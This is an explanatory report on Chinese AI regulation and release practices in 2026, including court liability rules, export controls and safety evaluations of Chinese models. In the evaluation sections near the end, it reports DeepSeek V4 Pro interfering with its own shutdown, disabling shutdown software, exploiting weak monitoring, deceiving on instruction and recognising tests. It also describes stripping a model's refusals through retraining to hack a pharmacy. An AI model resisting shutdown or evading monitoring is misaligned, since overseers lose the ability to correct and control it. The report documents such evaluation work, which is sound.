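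AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, places the draft within China's competition with Washington. The draft appeared a few weeks after Xi's visit to the White House and shortly before the two governments were due to resume their talks on AI, so it may have been a bargaining chip. But drafting had begun months earlier, and the dual-use system is what Beijing usually uses in trade disputes. American companies can also download the open models without China's permission, so threatening to withhold closed ones gives Beijing limited leverage. The ministry said the revision does not target any country, but it would be expected to say this whether or not the draft was a bargaining chip.

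The draft may give China more leverage over countries other than the United States. Yuyuan Tantian contrasts Chinese thresholds, which it calls objective and non-discriminatory, with American rules that sort countries into friends and rivals. It hopes that other governments will adopt the Chinese approach and give Beijing a larger say in global rules. The promise of easier exports for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization weakens that contrast, because it makes treatment depend partly on membership in a body that China founded. Membership could help a government in Africa or Southeast Asia that wants its own copy of a closed Chinese model.

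## September to December 2026: planned legislation, courts and enforcement

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), said the country would speed up work on a "basic and comprehensive" AI law. Wang, a deputy head of the agency's department for innovation and high technology, was speaking at a press conference on the new five-year plan. Caixin reported his remarks the next day and noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI. Schaefer's prediction of new AI laws had therefore not come true three and a half months after the Shanghai speech, although officials were openly working on one.

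### A law without a draft

Wang said officials would draw on China's experience of governing AI to write the general law, which would be the foundation for the rest of the system. They would also speed up legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and set safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI's whole life cycle.

The life-cycle standards could matter most to frontier developers because a standard that starts at development could cover models that a company trains and uses only internally, which the Interim Measures exempt. Their effect depends on whether they are mandatory and whether they test for anything beyond bad content. Wang gave no date for the standards and presented no draft.

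In Caixin's account, Wang mentioned neither loss of control nor any company, but other press reports made the plan sound more specific. *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), from the news aggregator AiSeek, relays descriptions of the plan as one of the most comprehensive efforts yet to stop AI from escaping human control. It also names DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba as likely to fall under the rules, though almost any general AI law would cover those three.

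Most of what Wang announced also predated Xi's speech. The five-year plan published in March already called for a "full life-cycle risk management system for AI" and clearer responsibilities for developers, operators and users, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). The justice minister, He Rong, said the same month that the government would speed up research on AI legislation. In May the State Council included faster work on comprehensive AI legislation in its plan for the year, along with rules on data, computing power and algorithms, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The NDRC repeated the pledge at the end of July, two weeks after the speech, according to MLex's *China targets AI infrastructure bottlenecks, pushes AI law under new 5-year plan*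 (2026).

The State Council's May plan does support Schaefer's view of where policy is heading. The State Council had planned a draft AI law in 2023, but Chambers, a legal directory, describes a later shift towards promoting AI within existing law while officials kept studying a unified one. The May plan moved back towards a general law, only weeks after two articles in state media had argued against one.

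In its plan, the State Council said it would submit an amendment of the Road Traffic Safety Law to the legislature but promised only to accelerate work on AI legislation, which shows that this work was still at an early stage. A serious accident could still speed up AI legislation, because the legislature has an emergency procedure.

### What scholars would put in the law

Chinese law professors have published far more draft text than the government. The Nanjing University draft of April 2026 is 13 pages long, while the two earlier drafts, from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law, are about 30 pages each. Chen Kun, who led the Nanjing draft, wants a short basic law with separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector. Scholars at Zhejiang University had added their own draft by mid-October.

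The Nanjing scholars' draft would give developers, providers, deployers and users different duties, according to AI Safety in China. Its high-risk category depends mostly on where people use a system, such as a hospital, a court or a power grid, although one clause covers capabilities that could cause systemic risk. The draft leaves the details to later regulations, so it doesn't specify which tests frontier developers should run. An earlier scholars' draft from 2024, translated by CSET, would more directly require developers and providers to assess and explain the safety risks of their products and set up human supervision and audits.

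The 2025 version of the Model Law is still the most generous text on open source. It permits developers to train open models on copyrighted material unless the creators opt out. AI Safety in China describes no comparable exemption in the Nanjing draft, so a laboratory that publishes its weights would apparently have the same duties as one that keeps them private. The 2024 draft encouraged developers to build limits on use into their products, but users of open weights can remove such limits.

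### The Supreme People's Court and fault

On 7 September the Supreme People's Court published a 24-article opinion on disputes involving AI, which took effect the same day. It sets out how lower courts should apply existing laws, above all the Civil Code. Judges could not wait for a new statute because people were already suing over cloned voices, invented facts and crashes in assisted-driving mode. The court quoted Xi's closing warning from Shanghai when it presented the opinion, but according to its newspaper, People's Court Daily, it had set up the drafting group in 2025, before the speech.

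Under Article 3, a victim has to show that someone was at fault unless a statute provides otherwise. Sun Haoliang, a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, explains in *规则转译* (2026) how this works for different kinds of AI. A self-driving car can injure people directly, so it comes under product liability, and the court asks whether the product was defective. Generative AI produces information, so the ordinary rule of fault applies. Judges expect more care from a company that offers it for medical or financial use, but they still have to find fault.

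The opinion lists a system's degree of autonomy among the factors for judging fault, along with the setting, transparency, the possible harm, what the developer did to prevent it and what was technically feasible. Judges also consider how far the user could foresee and control the damage. In many cases the duty of care will naturally rise with autonomy, though the court does not state this. A company whose agent makes payments unsupervised has more reason to build in limits than one whose chatbot drafts letters, because the customer has fewer chances to catch a mistake. A judge could still put much of the blame on a customer who gave the agent access to every account.

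For hosted services, the court adapted a rule written for websites. Once a victim notifies the provider, the provider must promptly stop the model from generating the offending content. If a user deliberately provoked the output, the provider may also have to block the prompts that produced it. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, explained in Beijing News that providers cannot foresee every prompt or check every answer. According to the court's newspaper, they can still be liable without notice if they ignore an obvious infringement.

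None of these remedies works on downloaded weights, which the developer no longer controls.

### An exemption for code modules

The court tells judges to distinguish open models from closed ones by how their risks spread and who can control them. Developers have little control over a model after publishing its weights, which is a reason to hold them less responsible for what users do. There is also reason to expect more care from them before publication, because an open model's risks spread further.

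A separate clause offers developers of open-source software "appropriate" exemptions, depending on the licence, their safety measures and how much they disclose. For example, if a developer provides some of the code modules needed for AI software free of charge and publicly explains their functions and security risks, a court may find it not liable when someone else uses the modules to infringe. The court's commentary, which Yicai quotes in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026), justifies this on the grounds that free providers earn nothing from the licence and generally have little control over later users.

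Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University summed this up on state television as an exemption for open source, and said that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. The clause is narrower than his summary. It covers "some code modules", and it is unclear whether a complete set of weights counts as a module or as code. It appears among the articles on intellectual property, so it is also unclear whether it would apply in a case about hacking or fraud. A court "may" grant the exemption, so a developer cannot count on it. Alibaba would also find it harder to argue that it earns nothing, because it asks companies hosting its largest Qwen 3.8 model for a share of their revenue. Fang Jianzhong, a law professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, wrote in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* (2026) that the limits of exemption for both open and closed models still need clearer rules.

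Many developers may not meet the disclosure condition either. The lawyer You Yunting checked model licences on Hugging Face and published his findings the day after the opinion came out, in *最高院出台新规* (2026). DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 came with short disclaimers that rejected all liability but described no functions or risks. The licence for a small Qwen 3.8 model had longer disclaimers but didn't describe them either. You Yunting thought companies kept disclaimers short so that customers' lawyers would raise fewer objections. He expected companies to add intended uses, known weaknesses, forbidden uses and a way to report flaws. His test may be too strict, since the court asks for a public explanation but does not require it to be in the licence. A frank technical report published with the weights might be enough.

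### A stolen customer database

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou publishes a free coding model under the MIT licence. A man in Wuhan retrains it until it stops refusing harmful requests, uses it to break into an online pharmacy and sells the records of 40,000 customers. The pharmacy sues both the man and the laboratory.

The man is plainly at fault and has probably committed a crime, but he may have no money, so the pharmacy's best hope of compensation is to sue the laboratory. No special rule of strict liability seems to apply, so the judge would ask whether the laboratory was careless. The laboratory would point out that it had trained the model to refuse such requests and that the man removed this safeguard. The pharmacy would reply that everyone in the field knows users can remove safeguards, and that the laboratory could have tested the model for hacking or offered it only as a hosted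 service.

To use the exemption, the laboratory would have to persuade the judge that weights count as a code module, that the clause applies beyond intellectual property and that it had explained the risks. If it could show only the MIT licence, it would probably fail on the last point. It would have a much better case if it had published its hacking tests and a clear warning. But the pharmacy could then cite that warning as proof that the laboratory knew what it was releasing, and the opinion does not settle which argument should win.

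If the laboratory lost the exemption, the pharmacy would still have to prove fault to hold it liable. But the prospect of such a suit gives developers a reason to test and disclose, which the filing rules do not. That reason is weak where the likely victims are abroad or the damage is far larger than any company could pay, and a court acts only after the harm has happened.

Copyright cases put more immediate pressure on developers. A developer that denies infringement must produce records of its training data and process. Xiao Youdan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told Yicai that this requirement was the most groundbreaking part of the rules on intellectual property, because it lets courts look inside the "black box". The court did not decide whether training on other people's work without permission is itself an infringement.

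### What regulators punished

Enforcement became stricter in 2026, mainly because of labelling requirements and new rules for particular kinds of service (China Briefing, *2026 AI Regulations in China*, 2026). Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* similarly describes a shift from writing rules to active supervision.

Officials and legal guides give better figures for rules and paperwork than for punishments. An official of the China Internet Network Information Center said in China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) that Chinese authorities had written about 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025. That count starts a year before the speech, so it cannot show that the speech led to a surge in regulation. The industry ministry counted nearly 200 key AI standards in August, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key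 standards for AI sector* (2026). Regulators had approved thousands of algorithm filings by October 2025, according to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

The IAPP lists the possible penalties as investigations, fines on a company and the managers responsible, suspension of business and, at worst, criminal charges. Any fine on a chatbot provider must be based on a law other than the Interim Measures.

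Courts have also ruled on AI-generated content. People's Court Daily mentions two suits over "hallucinations", answers in which a model invents facts. The court found the provider not liable in the first such case in China, but the court in the other case, which concerned invented criminal accusations, held the defendant responsible.

No known Chinese penalty in 2026 concerned a model's dangerous capabilities or the publication of its weights. The nearest case is the CAC campaign that Sheehan described to ChinaTalk. MiniMax added safeguards against malicious code after the campaign, but Sheehan did not mention a fine. The absence of penalties is weak evidence that officials are content with open releases, because no binding rule limits a model's hacking capabilities. An inspector who objected to a model would have had little to cite and might have contacted the company informally instead.

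### A frontier developer's duties in December 2026

The major Chinese developers run public chatbots or programming interfaces, so they have to file, pass the content tests and label what their services generate. Far fewer rules apply to publishing model weights.

| Instrument | Status | Effect on publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | Binding since 2023 | Borderline case or outside the rules |
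| Labelling rules | Binding since September 2025 | Cover services; users of downloaded weights can leave labels out |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | In force since January 2026 | States policy and sets no test |
| Ethics review rules | Binding; issued in April 2026 | A committee reviews the project before it goes ahead |
| Supreme People's Court opinion | Guides courts since September 2026 | Possible liability for fault after harm |
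| MOFCOM registration | Binding since October 2026 | The developer registers listed technology before release |
| Revised export catalogue | Draft; comments closed on 15 November | Would require an automatic licence for the largest or highest-ranked models |
| Framework 3.0 | Guidance | None that is binding |
| General AI law and life-cycle standards | Intention | None yet |

The ethics review comes closest to a safety check before release. According to CMS, Chinese ethics rules single out systems that strongly influence people's behaviour or health, models that can mobilise the public, and highly autonomous decision-making where safety or health is at risk. An agent that controls a chemical plant fits the last group. A general coding model that is excellent at breaking into networks does not clearly fit any of them, although a committee could still object to it.

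Before publishing such a model, a laboratory therefore has to satisfy its own committee or a hired outside centre, and may have to fill in a form for MOFCOM. Neither step includes a state test of the model's hacking or biology capabilities. The life-cycle standards Wang promised could add such a test if the authorities make them mandatory.

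## July to December 2026: model testing and developers' release rules

In the second half of 2026, two of China's leading open-model developers began testing more openly for dangerous abilities. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners before publishing the weights, and DeepSeek hired an outside group to examine one of its models, then published rules for its own releases. Kendra Schaefer had said the most likely short-term result of Xi's speech was more testing before release, but she was predicting regulation, and by early December no Chinese regulator was known to require tests of models' hacking or biological skills.

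### Testing bodies and their powers

No Chinese agency has the job of examining every frontier model before its release. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In Chinese, it is called a research network, and several institutions do the testing.

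The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed think tank under the industry ministry, released version 2.0 of its AI safety benchmark on 10 February 2026. The first version, launched in 2024, covered content, resistance to attack and applications. AI Safety in China reported that CAICT had added a "frontier safety" category, which includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. CAICT was therefore measuring these risks five months before Xi spoke about them in Shanghai.

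The industry ministry also leads the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which on 13 July invited companies and experts to help build another benchmark. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, lists its six dimensions, none of which is about hacking or weapons: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The centre wants to combine automated stress tests with human checks to catch invented facts, data leaks and "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards. It plans to cover 31 risks in five categories. The 2025 national standard for generative AI also lists 31 risks, so the centre may be building a better test for the content risks the standard already covers.

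The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, works with Concordia AI on the most serious dangers and published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0 with it. The framework sets out categories of "red lines", levels of danger that developers should not cross. Unlike TC260's similarly named framework, it is advice from researchers to developers, and no regulator backs it.

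| Body | What it contributes | Known power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| CAC, using TC260's standard | Checks on public services, mostly on content | Can refuse a filing or suspend a service |
| CAICT | Benchmark that includes frontier risks | None |
| National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre | Planned benchmark for 31 risks | None |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Research and red lines for developers | None |
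| Concordia AI | Risk monitoring and commissioned evaluations | None |

The institutions that know most about dangerous capabilities therefore depend on developers' cooperation, or test models that anyone can already use. In July, Paul Triolo found little public evidence that the best of them could demand early access, and no rule published since has given them that right. CAICT may gain some influence through ethics reviews. It said in the spring that it would explore setting up a service centre for them, according to AI Safety in China. A company that hired the centre for its compulsory review would have to show CAICT its plans before the project went ahead.

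### Kimi K3 under American and British tests

Foreign governments were quicker to publish results on a leading Chinese model. On 23 July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, a week after Moonshot announced the model and four days before it uploaded the weights.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. One, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The tester gives the model a known flaw and records how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it on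 an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

In the other test, models try to take over a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models managed it in six and seven.

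The testers concluded that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it and gives it a way in. The simulated network was easier to attack than real ones because it had no defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms and was built with a path to the end. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the tests, whereas the testers had to disable the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

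Although only one in ten attempts succeeded, a person who has the weights can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Each attempt used at most 100 million tokens, which would have cost between US$140 and US$440 at Z.ai's June prices for GLM-5.2. Ten attempts are a small sample, so the true success rate could be well above or below 10%, and a real company might notice the early failures. A provider can spot a customer who launches the same attack 20 times, but no provider monitors a copy that someone runs privately.

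TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that Moonshot released the weights under its own licence. By late October the company was restricting Kimi's help with cyberattacks, according to a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Any new limit in the hosted service would not change the copies of the weights downloaded since July.

Concordia AI reported on 12 August that risk had grown across the industry. The indices in its Frontier AI Risk Monitor had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. The monitor uses benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) to rate models for misuse and loss of control. In May, Concordia had found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. It launched a new version of the monitor at the Shanghai conference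 three weeks before the August report, so changes in the tests may account for part of the rise. An increase in risk is consistent with the government testers' results, in which each new Chinese model was better at hacking than the one before.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model much better at hacking than K3. The company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would not release the weights to the public for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained this skill by letting the model practise in controlled environments.

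GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It came third among the models Z.ai tested on ExploitBench, behind those two. Z.ai also said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers.

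During the delay, only selected security partners could use the full model, and only in controlled environments. Z.ai used the time to test and strengthen its safety and security controls. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs at their maintainers' request. It argued that defenders need open tools as much as attackers do, and wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield". It admitted that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

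Z.ai later released the model's weights. The lawyer You Yunting had read the model's licence on Hugging Face by 8 September, and users there have since posted test results and questions about running the model. So Z.ai either met its timetable or missed it by no more than about eleven days. It also released the weights of a smaller version with 320 billion parameters, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence.

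The DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Z.ai's sequence resembles the one Matt Sheehan had expected the government to impose on China's first Mythos-like model, but Z.ai adopted it without any public government order.

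Two weeks is a short time to fix software, though. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, and hospitals and power companies can take much longer to install the repair. Jordan Schneider had worried that defenders would not be ready when such a delay ended. Z.ai announced when it would publish GLM-5.3's weights before its partners had finished their checks. The partners could have persuaded Z.ai to wait longer, but Axios mentions no result that would have obliged it to.

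### DeepSeek's model with and without guardrails

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which was published in late November. Concordia AI designed the tests and ran them through the model's API. DeepSeek agreed on the fee in advance and could not revise or veto the findings.

The testers compared the model with its April predecessor, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol in five areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They ran the tests with and without guardrails, the extra safeguards a provider puts around a hosted model.

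In all five areas, V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models. It could help users find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and could help with laboratory problems that have both peaceful and harmful uses. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's. It also refused more often than its predecessor to persuade people on harmful topics, though still clearly less often than the other models.

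The most striking result was that the model interfered with its own shutdown in 40% of the relevant tests without guardrails and in 12% with them. TC260 had warned of this behaviour in September, and this result gave a figure for it in a well-known Chinese model.

The 40% figure is a poor estimate of what would happen in an office or a factory. Concordia AI found that the model frequently recognised that it was being tested, especially in tests of this kind, and advises caution in interpreting the results. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual, or may treat the situation as a game. The difference between the two figures is more reliable than either figure alone, because the testers used the same model and changed the guardrails.

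DeepSeek's own service includes guardrails, but a firm that downloads the weights has to build its own and may not know that it needs them. When Concordia AI's attackers adapted their prompts to the model's defences, its safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails raised the scores by 18 to 47 points, depending on the area. Someone with the weights can also retrain the model, but the tests used an interface and could not cover this. The results without guardrails may therefore understate what a determined user could do.

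Another Chinese safety group, Fangcun AI, had reached similar conclusions a month earlier. AsiaOne reported in *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) that the group found better safety controls in the model than in DeepSeek's earlier ones. But the model could still switch off shutdown software, exploit weak monitoring and follow orders to deceive during long tasks.

### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December

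About a week after Concordia AI's report, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It requires DeepSeek to approve a model once for its website and API and again before publishing the weights, though companies often make these two decisions together. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, points out that a model approved for the hosted service does not automatically qualify for open release.

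Cheng (2026) describes the procedure in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. In each of the four areas, evaluators assess what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk enough. DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that also tends to do so. Before any open release, evaluators repeat the tests without the service's guardrails.

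They then compare the model with the strongest open models and with the best closed ones, and assign a tier in each area.

| Tier | Position in one risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open model, below the best closed ones | Red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without guardrails and approval by the ethics committee |
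| L3 | Level with or above the best closed models | As a rule, no release unless the analysis finds a documented safety margin below the red line |

At L2, developers should prefer safeguards that still work after release, such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data, and should consider publishing in stages. In the red-line analysis, evaluators judge how likely and serious each harm is, and how uncertain they are about those judgments. They also record how much the model adds to existing dangers, and how much it adds in combination with other models.

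If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The ethics committee has at least seven members, with a chair and two deputies, drawn from management and from teams including safety, legal affairs and product. It may invite outside experts, but all its regular members work for DeepSeek, so the final decision stays inside the company.

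DeepSeek also promises to issue a model card with every general-purpose release, in which it will confirm that it has completed the assessment, summarise the results and give its reasons for publishing the model. It does not promise to publish the full analysis of the safety margin, so outsiders would learn that DeepSeek had found a margin but might not be able to check its size.

### A hypothetical model with uneven abilities

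DeepSeek uses expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, but made-up scores out of 100 make the procedure easier to follow. Suppose its next model is excellent at hacking but ordinary at most other things.

| Risk area | Strongest open model | Best closed model | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 70 | 85 | 88 | L3 |
| Chemistry and biology | 60 | 80 | 64 | L2 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 75 | 40 | L1 |
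| Loss of control | 50 | 70 | 45 | L1 |

The new model averages about 59, the same as the strongest open model. DeepSeek's evaluators would find one area at L3, which a company that looked only at the average would miss.

They test the hosted service with the model's filters on. The filters stop nearly all the attack requests and DeepSeek can close suspicious accounts, so the company approves the launch. They then test the model for open release with the filters off and find that it can take over a small company's network without help. They conclude that this leaves no margin below the red line, so DeepSeek is not allowed to publish the weights.

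DeepSeek could wait or retrain the model to make it less capable of cyberattacks. If the cyber score fell to 74, the model would be at L2 in two areas. DeepSeek would repeat the analysis and the tests without guardrails, add lasting safeguards and ask the committee for approval. It might then publish the weaker version and keep the stronger one on its own servers, which would leave foreign users who depend on local copies with the weaker version.

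The comparison also changes as rivals release new models. If a rival published an open model with a cyber score of 90, DeepSeek's original model would drop from L3 to L1 in that area even though it hadn't changed. This is partly reasonable, because attackers could download the rival's model instead. But if every developer used the same rule, the least cautious company would set the level for all of them. Evaluators could notice this problem by recording how much a model adds in combination with others, provided they do so for L1 models too.

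The choice of test can also change a model's tier. If an evaluator had applied DeepSeek's tiers to GLM-5.3, its CyberGym score, which was higher than those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, would have pointed to L3. Its ExploitBench score, which was lower than both, would have pointed to L2. Z.ai could have published the model after a committee vote at L2 but would have needed a documented safety margin at L3.

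V4 Pro 0813 would apparently be at L1 in every area, since Concordia AI found its dangerous abilities below those of the best open model in each. The tiers rank models by what they can do, so V4 Pro 0813's tendency to resist shutdown would have to come up in the ordinary assessment, which has no published pass mark.

### Government pressure, business interests and the companies' own judgement

The best evidence of government influence is the name of DeepSeek's committee. The ethics rules of April 2026 require companies to set up committees to review AI projects, and DeepSeek calls its own an AI science and technology ethics committee (人工智能科技伦理委员会). DeepSeek probably had to create the committee anyway and then gave it a larger task. The company is also partly state-owned, and Graylin and colleagues report that its valuation rests partly on expected state support. A company in that position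 would take notice of the president's warning about loss of control even without a written order.

Z.ai had attended the commerce ministry's talks on overseas access a few weeks before it delayed GLM-5.3. The timing is consistent with government pressure, but the terms of the delay are less so. A two-week wait that ended with the weights on an American website would have done little for officials who feared foreign access, and those worried about attacks on Chinese banks would probably have asked for longer. In July, the heads of Chinese laboratories had told Graylin that nobody was pressing them to close their weights. The October draft on export controls, which included automatic licences for open source, did not require any of the tests that DeepSeek adopted.

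Both companies had business reasons. Z.ai's warning was also an advertisement, because security teams will want to try a model described as too dangerous to publish yet. The delay kept the model in the news for two weeks and did the company little harm. DeepSeek's policy may reassure foreign companies that need evidence of safety before they install a Chinese model. Its four risk areas closely match those in the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, and "systemic risk" is the term used in European law. European customers would still have to do some of their own testing, as ChinaTechNews notes, but the familiar structure makes that work easier.

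Business interests explain the commissioned evaluation less well. DeepSeek gave up the right to block the report, which was then published and showed that its model often resisted shutdown. A company that only wanted good publicity would have kept a veto or asked for a private report. No known rule required the evaluation, or the tests without guardrails that DeepSeek has since promised. The decision to commission the evaluation without a veto is the strongest sign that some people at the company take these dangers seriously. It also suggests a change since the summer, when Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a compliance matter and largely left loss of control out of their priorities.

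Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, discusses DeepSeek's policy alongside OpenAI's announcement on 18 November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model until January. These announcements may have influenced when DeepSeek published its policy, though it probably didn't write the policy in the three days after Anthropic's announcement. Liu doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

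That conflict has hardly arisen so far. Z.ai accepted a two-week delay, and DeepSeek's rules would not have held back the model that Concordia AI tested. The rules will start to put DeepSeek at a disadvantage when it has a model at L3 and a Chinese competitor is about to publish a similar one.
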